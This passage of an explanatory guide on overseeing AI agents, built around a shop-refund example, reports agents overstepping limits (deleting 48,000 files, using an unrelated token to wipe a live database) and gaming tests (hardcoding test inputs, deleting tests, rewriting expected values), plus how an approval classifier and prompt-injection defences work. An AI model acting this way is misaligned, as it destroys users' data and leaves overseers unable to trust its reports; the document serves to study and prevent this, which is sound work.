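| Status | Stop. Do not enter the amounts until the owner confirms whether the prices include tax. Until then, draft the customer messages but do not send them. |
| Inputs | orders.csv, exported from the shop on December 3, 2026, at 09:14, 200 rows. Refund policy, version of November 20. |
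| Assumption | The prices exclude 20% tax. Neither the file nor the instruction mentions tax. |
| Calculation | Refund = price × 1.2. Example: order 1001, price 120.00, refund 144.00. |
| Changes | New files refunds.py and refunds.csv, with diffs. The agent also edited the shop's rounding code in a first attempt, then restored it. |
| Tool calls | Full log, saved by the harness. |
| Checks made | The script ran without errors. The list has 200 rows and no empty amounts. A second run gave the same results. |
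| Not checked | Whether any refund matches what the customer paid. |

"Amounts verified" accurately described the second run, but it left out the assumption and the fact that the amounts had not been compared with the payments. With the full record, the orchestrator can ask the owner one question before the desktop agent enters anything.

The coding agent may fail to identify its assumption about tax. It would then set the status to "ready" and leave the assumption line empty. Even so, the example in the calculation line would show a refund 24 euros larger than the price, which a person could notice without reading the script.

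## Setting permissions and limits before the agents act

Until the desktop agent starts entering refunds, the tax error exists only in a draft, and the owner could correct it a week later at no cost. Once the shop has paid a customer 144 euros and sent a message about it, a check can still find the mistake, but the owner has to ask the customer for 24 euros back. Checking finished work therefore works much better for drafts than for actions, so the owner has to decide in advance which actions the agents can take.

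### Sorting actions by the damage they can do

The right permission setting depends on whether an action changes anything, whether the user can undo it, and how many people, files or records it can affect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm from 0 to 10 based on the last two factors. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and leaking the company's entire source code scores 10.

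Whether the user can undo an action depends partly on what copies they have kept. A deleted folder, for example, is permanently lost unless there is a copy elsewhere.

For each kind of action, the user can allow it, have the agent ask first, allow it within a limit, have the agent rehearse it on a copy, or forbid it:

| Action | In the refund job | Setting to start from | Problem with the alternatives |
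|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading the order list | Allow, except for passwords and private files | Asking every time uses up the user's attention |
| Changes one thing the user can restore | Writing the refund list | Allow within one folder | A rehearsal costs more than repairing a mistake |
| Changes many things the user can restore | Importing 200 entries | Rehearse on a copy, then ask once | A prompt alone shows the command but not its effects |
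| Cannot be undone, small reach | Paying one refund | Allow up to a cap, or ask | Forbidding it would stop the job |
| Cannot be undone, wide reach | Deleting all customer records and their backups | Forbid | One careless approval is enough to lose everything |

Even read access can be risky, because an agent that can read a file containing a password can then use the password. The reliable way to forbid an action is to make it impossible, for example by keeping that password away from the agent. An instruction such as "never delete anything" is only text in the context, and the model may not follow it. Rehearsing a task on a copy is safe only if the copy is truly separate from the original.

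### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyzes historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. One task was to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project for testing. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote and ran its own script to delete the old copy, according to Antipov (2026) in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

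The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary Windows folder but leads to another place on the disk, in this case to the real project. The script followed the junctions and deleted files in the real project. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. It also deleted files from the folder where Git, a program that records every version of a project, keeps its local history.

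The agent told the developer that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished. The developer had no current copy on another machine, and SC Media UK describes the file history as unrecoverable. This account comes entirely from the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. Nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

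A sandbox that let the agent change files only inside the mirror would have stopped the deletion, because the operating system would have blocked changes to the real project. A more common sandbox allows changes anywhere in the project folder, which would not have helped if the agent had started in the real project. Antipov also points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run on Windows without WSL2, a Linux system inside Windows. A permission prompt would probably have failed too, since a sensible person could read a command to delete the old mirror and approve it. A dry run in which the script only counted the files might have worked, because a count of 55,550 would have looked suspicious for a copy with 7,332 files of its own.

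Other agents and models have made similar mistakes about where a folder is. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports losing about 240 GB after redirecting personal folders from one drive to another. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home folder for a temporary backup.

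### A professor's lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the whole current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), from a smaller outlet, dates this to November 4, 2026, and adds that Baude discovered the loss after returning from lunch. Which model and product he used is not public, so it is unclear what Baude had approved, but Claude evidently had access to far more than the old notes.

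Baude got everything back from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach. Without such a history, a synchronized folder is not a backup, because the service copies deletions too.

Renumbering pages requires changing one document, without deleting anything. If Baude had given Claude a folder containing only a copy of that document, the syllabus would have been safe. A ban on deleting would also have helped, although an agent can still destroy a file by overwriting it. Even an ordinary permission prompt might have been enough, since it would have stayed on the screen until Baude could answer it after lunch.

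### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. It lost its live database in April 2026, and its founder described the loss in a post written before the data was restored (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the service for testing. It ran into a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

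The agent needed a token, a password for programs, to do this. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, and the live database was gone nine seconds later. Afterward, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging.

Crane alerted Railway's management within ten minutes. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars the next morning. Crane spent that day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The data came back two days after the loss, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). Railway apparently recovered it from the copies it keeps at another site in case of hardware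 failure and other disasters.

Accounts of the case differ. Mallett reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane wrote that 30 hours had passed without a clear answer about recovery. Crane also wrote that every Railway token gave full access and that the backups were stored in the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, although the option was not obvious when creating a token, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Both agree that a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. A deletion through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours.

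The danger was already known. The forum post *PostgresSQL Volume lost* describes how a customer had deleted the wrong live volume with the same kind of request eleven days earlier. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

A token that worked only for domains, or only for staging, would have stopped the agent. So would storing the token where the agent could not read it. The written rules had no such effect. They told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, and the agent afterwards listed the rules it had broken. (That list is text the model generated after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.)

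Railway now also waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested by programs, so they can be reversed whatever led to the request. The delay covers the deletion of a volume, but a command inside a database can still erase its contents. The Railway user docrocket-mad lost data this way (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*) and had to ask Railway for the kind of recovery PocketOS received.

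### The few steps that change something

At Railway, one request did all the damage, after many steps that changed nothing. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the steps that change something, such as canceling a booking or issuing a refund, matter in ordinary work. In logs from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, these steps made up only 14% to 18% of the total.

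For each task, the researchers compared an attempt with a successful one. They counted how many more or fewer state-changing steps the attempt contained, and did the same for steps that only gather information. A logistic regression then estimated how much each difference of one step reduced the odds of success:

| Model | Tasks | One state-changing step more or fewer | One information step more or fewer |
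|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | −96% | −19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Shop | −92% | −9% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | −87% | −4% |
| GPT-5 | Shop | −65% | −1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | −91% | −11% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Shop | −55% | −2% |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an agent with an 80% chance of success has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 96% lowers its chance of success to about 14%, while cutting them by 19% lowers it to 76%.

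Part of this result is unsurprising, because an extra cancellation, unlike an extra search, leaves the records wrong. The method also counts steps without looking at their content, so it would miss a refund of 144 euros in place of 120. Still, the figures support focusing most of the available attention on about one step in six.

The researchers built a safeguard on this idea. Before a state-changing step, a second model restates the relevant rules for the agent, describes the planned action in plain words and prompts the user to confirm it. The safeguard also trims old material from the context. With it, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose by 28% on the airline tasks, 11% on the shop tasks and 7% on a set of software repairs, relative to its earlier scores. But a simulated user confirmed each action in the customer-service tasks, so those results don't account for real users getting tired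 of answering.

### Why people approve by habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. About 62% of users have also avoided prompts by turning off permission checks at some point or telling Claude Code to stop prompting them about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off.

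An experiment gives better evidence that people approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling the testers what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own files may do better. But having little to lose less easily explains why refusals became rarer over a session.

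People look more closely at some other questions, such as whether to approve a plan. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans are easier to understand than shell commands and come up less often, and people may also reject them as a matter of taste. Even so, asking the shop's owner one question about a batch of refunds seems more useful than asking about each of a thousand clicks.

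Desktop agents can have the opposite problem of asking too little. Anthropic requires Claude to get permission for each application, but permission to use an accounting program doesn't limit the number or size of the refunds Claude can issue.

### Letting software approve actions

Claude Code usually starts in auto mode, where a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow actions that could do real damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version. It allowed reading and searching without review, as well as edits inside the project folder, because the user could inspect and reverse those edits with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions went to the classifier. A quick first pass flagged anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasoned about the flagged actions and allowed most of the harmless ones.

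The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requests. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool output because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

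Teams of agents need an additional check. Inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message, so every task appears to come from the user. The classifier therefore reviews the instruction when the orchestrator delegates the work, and reviews the subagent's actions before the subagent returns its results to the orchestrator.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected six that it had allowed. Requiring human approval in addition to auto mode's classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands by less than one percentage point.

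The error rate depends heavily on the kind of action. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used requests with a clear goal but an unclear target or acceptable risk. Its figures below come from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, and the other figures come from Anthropic.

| Test of auto mode | Risky actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
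|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Anthropic staff's agents, early version | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Invented attempts to leak data, early version | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not tested |
| Dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not tested |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests, early version | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

The 81% comes from cases chosen to be difficult, and much of it from file edits that never reach the classifier. It is a poor estimate for everyday work, but it is a reason to be careful with vague instructions. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own tests. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a loosely related request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not clearly agreed to have its history permanently deleted.

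Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose manual approval may do riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review actions that make high-stakes changes to live systems.

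Codex has a similar automatic reviewer. Anthropic, a competitor, paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two on prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions that try to hijack the agent. With automatic review, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access. None of the 720 attacks on the Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But even with the checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of Claude's advantage came from the models themselves. The test did not measure ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

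### Settings for the refund job

Since an automatic reviewer would probably let the 144-euro refund through, limits on amounts and numbers fit this job better:

| Step | Setting |
|---|---|
| Read the order list and the refund policy | Allow |
| Write the script and the refund list | Allow in one new folder that contains only copies |
| Use the accounting program | Allow through a separate login that can enter refunds but not delete records |
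| Enter the first five refunds | Allow, each up to the amount the customer paid |
| Enter the other 195 | Ask once, after the owner has compared the first five with the payments |
| Send the messages | Ask, and keep them as drafts until the owner has approved the refunds |
| Change permissions or open the backup | Forbid |

The cap on each refund has to be the amount the customer paid, according to the payment records. A fixed cap of 200 euros per refund would allow the 144-euro refund, even though it exceeds the payment. A cap on the total would act too late, because if every customer had paid 120 euros and was refunded 144, a limit of 24,000 euros would stop the agents only after 166 wrong refunds. The accounting program or the payment service has to enforce the cap, because the agent could ignore one that is only written in its instructions.

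The first batch limits the loss if the cap fails or the program has none. Five wrong refunds would cost the shop 120 euros, and 200 would cost 4,800. Five are enough to reveal the tax error, since the script makes it on every order, but they would probably miss an error that affects only a few orders. If four of the 200 refunds were wrong, a random batch of five would include at least one only about 10% of the time. The owner should therefore choose varied orders, such as the largest, one with a discount and one with a different tax rate.

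An agent may also repeat a request because it received no answer the first time. tianpan.co (2026) recommends attaching a fixed identifier to every action so the receiving system can recognize a repeat and avoid carrying it out again. For the refunds, the identifier could be the order number if the shop allows only one refund per order.

Before the agents make their first entry, the owner should copy the accounting data to a drive that is then unplugged, or to an online account whose password is not on the computer. This prevents the agents from deleting the copy along with the original, which seems to have happened at PocketOS. It makes sense to try restoring the copy once, and to keep other people out of the accounting program while the agents work, because restoring the copy would erase anything those people had entered since it was made. Restoring the copy can repair the shop's records,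 but it cannot reverse a payment or recall a message.

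## Why an agent passes its own faulty work

The coding agent in the refund job checked its list before handing it over, and every check passed even though every refund was 20% too high. A self-check is any test or inspection an agent runs on its own work. Agents often stop once their self-checks pass, so they don't keep looking for mistakes the checks missed.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, give three reasons to distrust an agent's approval of its own work. The agent may aim to pass the tests rather than to do what the user wants. It may misread the task and repeat the same mistake in both its code and its tests. Or it may test only the cases it thought of.

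### Aiming at the tests

An agent that can stop as soon as the tests pass may stop with a wrong program, because tests try only a few of the possible inputs and many wrong programs can pass them. Suppose the refund tests require 200 rows with no empty amounts, and one order in the file has no price. A script that enters zero for that order would pass, so the agent could finish without asking the owner for the price.

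Researchers detect this with hidden tests, which the agent never sees. Sion and April define an "evaluation gap" as the share of programs that pass the visible tests minus the share that pass hidden tests of the same specification. If 90 of 100 programs pass the visible tests and 60 pass the hidden ones, the gap is 30 points. On SpecBench, a benchmark they cite, leading agents passed the visible tests but failed hidden tests that combined several features. Some agents had written the visible tests' inputs into their programs. Another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, uses tests that contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. Some agents deleted tests, and others changed how basic operators work in the program.

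An agent can also follow a bad test in good faith. In a case from *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), an automatic test typed text into a web page before the page was ready, which no real user had done. To make the test pass, the agent bypassed the page's normal input handling.

Instructions can encourage shortcuts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. An orchestrator that shows its workers one another's submissions may therefore spread cheating.

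How often an agent cheats also depends on its model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 scenarios, reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates also include cheating unrelated to tests, such as deleting another team's file to free up space, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

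### One misreading in both the code and the test

An agent that never cheats can still misunderstand the task. In the refund job, the coding agent wrongly believes that the prices exclude tax, so its script multiplies each price by 1.2. It then writes a test for a 120-euro order and uses the same belief to calculate the expected result, 144 euros. The script returns 144, so the test passes.

More tests of this kind would not catch the tax error, because the agent's expected amounts contain the same error. Tests that a price of 60 gives 72 and a price of 10 gives 12 would also pass. They would catch a typo in the code, such as 1.02 for 1.2, because the result would differ from the expected amount. A test that took its expected amount from the payment records would fail, since the customer paid 120.

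*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) reports the same thing in engineering software. The model Kimi K3 had to write a program that calculates the stress in a material stretched so far that it stays deformed. It misread one of the material's parameters and used the misreading in both the program and the expected test results. The program passed the model's own tests but failed four of the researchers' five checks.

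Asking the agent to look again may not help either. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent reviewing its work usually still has the reasoning that led to the wrong choice, and can accept it again for the same reason. In one example, an agent had to let users correct the failed fields of a data record without changing the fields that were already right. It considered a design that protected those fields but chose one that could overwrite them, and its program failed two of 69 tests. In another run, the researchers had the agent report its choice in the role of an advisor and reconsider it before writing any code, and the resulting program passed all 69 tests.

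According to *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), a model that sees faulty code before writing tests tends to treat the fault as intended and test for it. If the coding agent runs its script, sees 144 and copies that number into a test, the test can only confirm what the script already does. The paper therefore has its tester work from the task description without seeing the code.

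### Cases the agent did not think of

Suppose the owner had told the agent that the prices include tax, and the script handled ordinary orders correctly. One customer, however, had already received a partial refund in November. The agent would probably have written code for partial refunds if it had remembered them. If it forgot them, it won't write a test for them either, so its tests will pass.

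An agent can also write weak tests for a correct program. In Sion and April's own experiment, the agent's programs were correct, but its tests missed some of the faults the researchers later planted in the programs. Such gaps do no harm until someone changes the program and breaks an untested part.

Planting faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch is a common way to measure how good the tests are. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) repeatedly clarified the specifications it gave to coding agents. The agents' programs improved, and fewer of their tests rejected correct programs, but the tests still caught only a small share of the planted faults. Clearer instructions therefore seem to help an agent write a correct program more than they help it anticipate what could go wrong.

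Writing good tests is a somewhat separate skill from writing good code. Hamdi and colleagues had 15 models write programs and tests without running any code. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest programming score, with 87.1% of its programs correct, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on programs and 82.6% on tests. The two scores measure different things, so a gap between one model's scores means little, but the change in ranking suggests that the model that writes the best code does not always write the best tests.

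### How well ten agents checked their work

To measure how often self-checks fail, researchers need to know whether the work was right when the agent checked it. A log shows what the agent concluded, and a test of the final result shows how the job ended, but neither shows the state of the work at the time of the check. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) recovered that state by replaying the agents' work.

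The researchers had ten models attempt each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, three times. Three language models then read every log and marked the action that produced the first complete solution, one the agent could have submitted, whether right or wrong. The researchers started a fresh copy of the machine, ran the recorded commands up to that action and applied the benchmark's official tests. They compared the results with the agent's own first round of checks.

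In one task, an agent running the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that n + m equals m + n. The replay showed that its first complete version was wrong. The agent did not have this result, but it ran a proof checker and got an error on line 13. It rewrote the faulty step, ran the checker again and finished with a correct proof. The researchers counted this as an error found and repaired.

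The averages across the ten models were much less encouraging:

| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| First solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the checks found an error | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Errors found that the agent then repaired | 49.36% | 24–76% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.65% | 85–99% |
| Correct solutions that passed the checks | 90.25% | 87–93% |
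| Passes that were right | 51.52% | 30–67% |

Agents almost always checked their work, even though their basic instructions did not tell them to. But they found only about six in ten wrong first solutions and repaired about half of those, or roughly 30% of the total. The errors they reported were almost always real, but a solution in which they found no error was about as likely to be wrong as right.

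The stronger models did not find a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 found 49.6% of its wrong solutions, while the small Qwen3.5-9B found 69.8%. This is probably because a weak model makes more obvious mistakes, such as a program that does not start, while the mistakes left in a strong model's work are harder to see. However, GPT-5.5 fixed 75.5% of the errors it found, compared with 23.7% for Qwen3.5-9B.

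The study has limits. It counted any relevant inspection as a check, even confirming that a file existed, so in some of the passes the agent never tested whether the file's contents were right. Language models assigned the labels, and on a sample of 20 logs, their labels completely matched human-reviewed ones in only 77% to 87% of cases. The strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, now have several successors.

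### What a pass is worth

The 51.52% figure depends partly on how hard the tasks were. On average, only 31.93% of the first solutions were correct, so the checks mostly examined wrong work. On easier tasks, work that passed the same checks would be more likely to be correct.

Correct solutions passed 90.25% of the time. Since the checks found errors in 61.43% of wrong solutions, about 38.57% of wrong solutions passed too. If *p* is the share of first solutions that are correct, the chance that a passed solution is correct is:

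0.9025 × *p* ÷ (0.9025 × *p* + 0.3857 × (1 − *p*))

The table applies this to 1,000 solutions, and does the same for error signals:

| Correct first solutions | Correct ones that pass | Wrong ones that pass | Chance that a pass is right | Chance that an error signal is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 271 | 270 | 50% | 94% |
| 600 | 542 | 154 | 78% | 81% |
| 900 | 812 | 39 | 95% | 41% |

In every row, a pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by about 2.3. That turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 21 to 1, but a pass gives little assurance about work that was probably wrong to begin with. The last column shows that when nearly all the work is right, more than half of the error signals are false alarms, so an agent that trusts every one may try to fix correct work.

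The calculation ignores unresolved checks, such as tests that timed out, but these were under 1% of the total and change little. A bigger problem is that the calculation uses the same detection rate for every agent and task. For GPT-5.5, whose first solutions were correct 49% of the time, the formula predicts that 69% of passes will be correct, but only 64% were. Because strong models' remaining errors are harder to find, the 95% in the table is probably somewhat too high for them.

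For some errors, a passing test gives no evidence that the code is right. Suppose the coding agent is evenly split on whether the prices include tax, so its guess has a 50% chance of being right. Its test uses the same guess as its code, so the test passes whether or not the guess is right, and the chance remains 50%.

### What self-checking adds

Agents would do much worse without checking their work. In the study by Luo and colleagues, average accuracy rose from 31.93% for first solutions to 57.34% for final ones. Every model improved, by between 14.6 and 36.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, rising from 40.6% to 77.2% and matching much more expensive models.

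The gain reflects everything the agents did after their first complete solution, including repairs and further improvements, so checks alone do not account for it. Some first solutions were also just drafts that the agent planned to revise. But a repair usually starts with evidence that something is wrong, and the models that repaired more of the errors they found also had much higher final scores.

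Training can make agents better at checking and repairing their own work. In one study, a small model produced a first solution, a stronger model checked and repaired it, and the small model was then trained on the stronger model's part of the work. Across three models trained this way, the share of tasks solved rose by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. Somewhat over half of the average improvement came from work done after the first solution, and the rest came from better first solutions.

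Self-checks seem to work best when something other than the agent supplies the right answer. The proof checker in the GLM-5.2 example did not depend on the agent's idea of a valid proof. In the refund job, the coding agent could similarly check its work against a file of actual payments, if it had one and thought to use it.

### Passed tests in longer projects

Newer models have the same problem on larger tasks. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 software features from the histories of real projects. Each feature had two to ten stages. An agent received the specification for one stage at a time, built on its own earlier code and ran whatever tests it chose. Hidden tests then checked the code for that stage, but the agent never learned the result.

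The agent's last run of its own tests passed in 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behavior, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so the agent's own test results barely predicted whether the new behavior worked. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, the hidden tests passed in 68.6% of stages where its last run passed and 68.1% of those where it failed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) likewise found that agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a missed error.

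This is a weaker signal than in the terminal study, probably because Luo and colleagues recorded the first round of checks, while Wang and colleagues recorded the last test result. By then an agent has fixed most of the errors its tests can detect, and the remaining errors are largely ones the tests miss. A final pass can therefore be poor evidence that the work is correct, even when the earlier testing was useful.

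The reliability of a passed self-test also depends on whether the previous stage was right. The agent saw the same passing result either way, but 71.3% of passed self-tests were followed by a pass on the hidden tests when the previous stage was right, compared with only 24.5% when it was wrong.

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failed self-test, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its work or pre-existing. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 cases. Some of these explanations may have been right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failed self-test passed the hidden tests.

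More thorough testing helped somewhat. Stages passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time when the agent's checks covered every requirement in the specification, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. The remaining failures often came from checks that tested the right behavior but expected the wrong result, like the test that expects 144. The researchers examined 60 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent's checks covered every requirement and passed. In most of them, the agent had the information it needed, because the specification explicitly stated the first expectation the program failed to meet in 34 stages and implied it in 12 more.

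### How 249 wrong programs got through

Hamdi and colleagues looked more closely at what was wrong with the checks. Their tasks came from finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch and vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. Six models worked on 17 tasks in two different harnesses, where they could run and revise their code before submitting it. They submitted 926 programs, of which 249 were wrong. The researchers sorted the failed self-checks behind these 249 into six categories, and one program could belong to several:

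| Weakness in the self-check | Share of wrong programs | Example from the study | What it could look like in the refund job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested only a perfect cube, and the program failed on distorted shapes | Testing only full-price orders |
| Only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took symmetry and other general properties as proof that the calculation was right | Checking that the list has 200 positive amounts |
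| An error shared with the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 used the same misread parameter in the program and the tests | Expecting 144 for a price of 120 |
| A test changed to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output | Changing the expected refund from 120 to 144 |
| An edit after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed | Changing how the script rounds just before the handoff |
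| A test that is too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected result, so zero would have passed | Accepting any refund within 50 euros of the price |

The two most common weaknesses occurred together in 55% of the wrong programs. They are hard to notice in a closing message, because "all tests passed" is true and there may be many tests. A desktop agent can make a similar mistake by taking an entry on the screen as proof that the application saved it.

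These shares cover only programs that turned out to be wrong. Correct programs may have had equally narrow tests, so the figures do not show how much each weakness raises the risk of an error. Three language models categorized the programs. They agreed on the full set of labels for 104 of the 249 programs, and a fourth model decided the rest, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

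The remedies differ by category. Telling the agent to include unusual orders might widen its tests, and the harness could record every change to an expected result. An error that the tests share with the code is harder for the same agent to remove, and is the main reason to consider a second agent that has not seen the first one's reasoning.

Edits after the last test are the easiest to prevent. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in a harness that required the agent's most recent run to finish without an error but did not check that the agent submitted the same program it had run. Accepting only the exact version that passed would prevent this, whatever the quality of the tests.

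## What an unnoticed mistake does to later work

Suppose the shop's owner believes the message that all 200 refunds are ready and gives the agents more work. They use the refund list to update the monthly sales figures, calculate the tax the shop owes, and then draft a cash forecast. Even if they do each task perfectly, the results will be wrong because every refund on the list is 20% too high.

Cuadron and Gupta measured how unnoticed mistakes affect later work in software. In their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, coding agents work through long series of requests on the same program and get no feedback on whether their earlier work was right.

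### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA-Bench contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The researchers looked for points where developers had changed a program and its tests together. The new tests from each point became the hidden tests for one request, and a language model wrote the specification from those tests without seeing the developers' code. A request qualified only if its tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it.

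Ten models attempted every chain eight times. For each request, the agent gets a fresh context, the specification and the code from the previous request. It can write and run its own tests, and submits when it considers the work finished. A separate machine then runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never sees the result, and the next request follows whether or not the work was correct.

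The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success:

| What has to be right | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One request, starting from the developers' own code | About 95% on average |
| One request inside a chain, with no earlier request's tests still failing | 66–84%, depending on the model |
| The final code of a whole chain | 51% on average, 39–67% by model |
| Every request in a chain, at the time the agent submitted it | Just under 40% on average |

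The second figure is much lower than the first partly because one lasting error can count against many requests. Agents introduced a new failure in only 8.6% of requests. The third figure is higher than the fourth because it includes chains in which the agent made a mistake and repaired it before the end.

The benchmark covers only Python, and many of the projects are small. Only 29% of requests used a function, class or module that the previous request had introduced, so twenty requests don't amount to twenty dependent steps. A bigger concern is that models wrote and checked the specifications, and no person has reviewed them yet. An unclear specification can make good work look wrong. When a model re-examined 1,733 doubtful failures, it attributed 795 of them to faulty tests, about a sixth of all 4,787 failures. Other attempts had passed nearly all of the doubtful requests, so most were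 at least possible to complete. The true completion rate may be somewhat above 51%.

### How small failure rates add up

As with the thousand clicks in the refund job, small failure rates add up over a chain, even if no request gets harder. In BOBA-Bench, agents that had made no mistake so far made their first one at about 3% to 6% of requests, depending on the model. This rate did not fall as the chain went on. If *f* is the failure rate, the chance of completing 20 requests without a mistake is:

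(1 − *f*)²⁰

The formula gives 54% for a failure rate of 3% and 29% for a rate of 6%. The actual shares ranged from 56% for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 28% for Claude Opus 4.8. When given each model's own failure rate, the formula came within three percentage points of that model's actual share.

Cuadron and Gupta blame the low completion rate on agents building on their own unnoticed mistakes, but the formula suggests that those mistakes play a more limited role. It describes a chain only up to the first mistake, before the agent has anything faulty to build on, and it already explains why most chains contain at least one. Unnoticed mistakes matter after that point. Of the 1,697 first attempts in which something broke, only 360 passed every test at the end.

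### Who wrote the code, and whether anyone checked it

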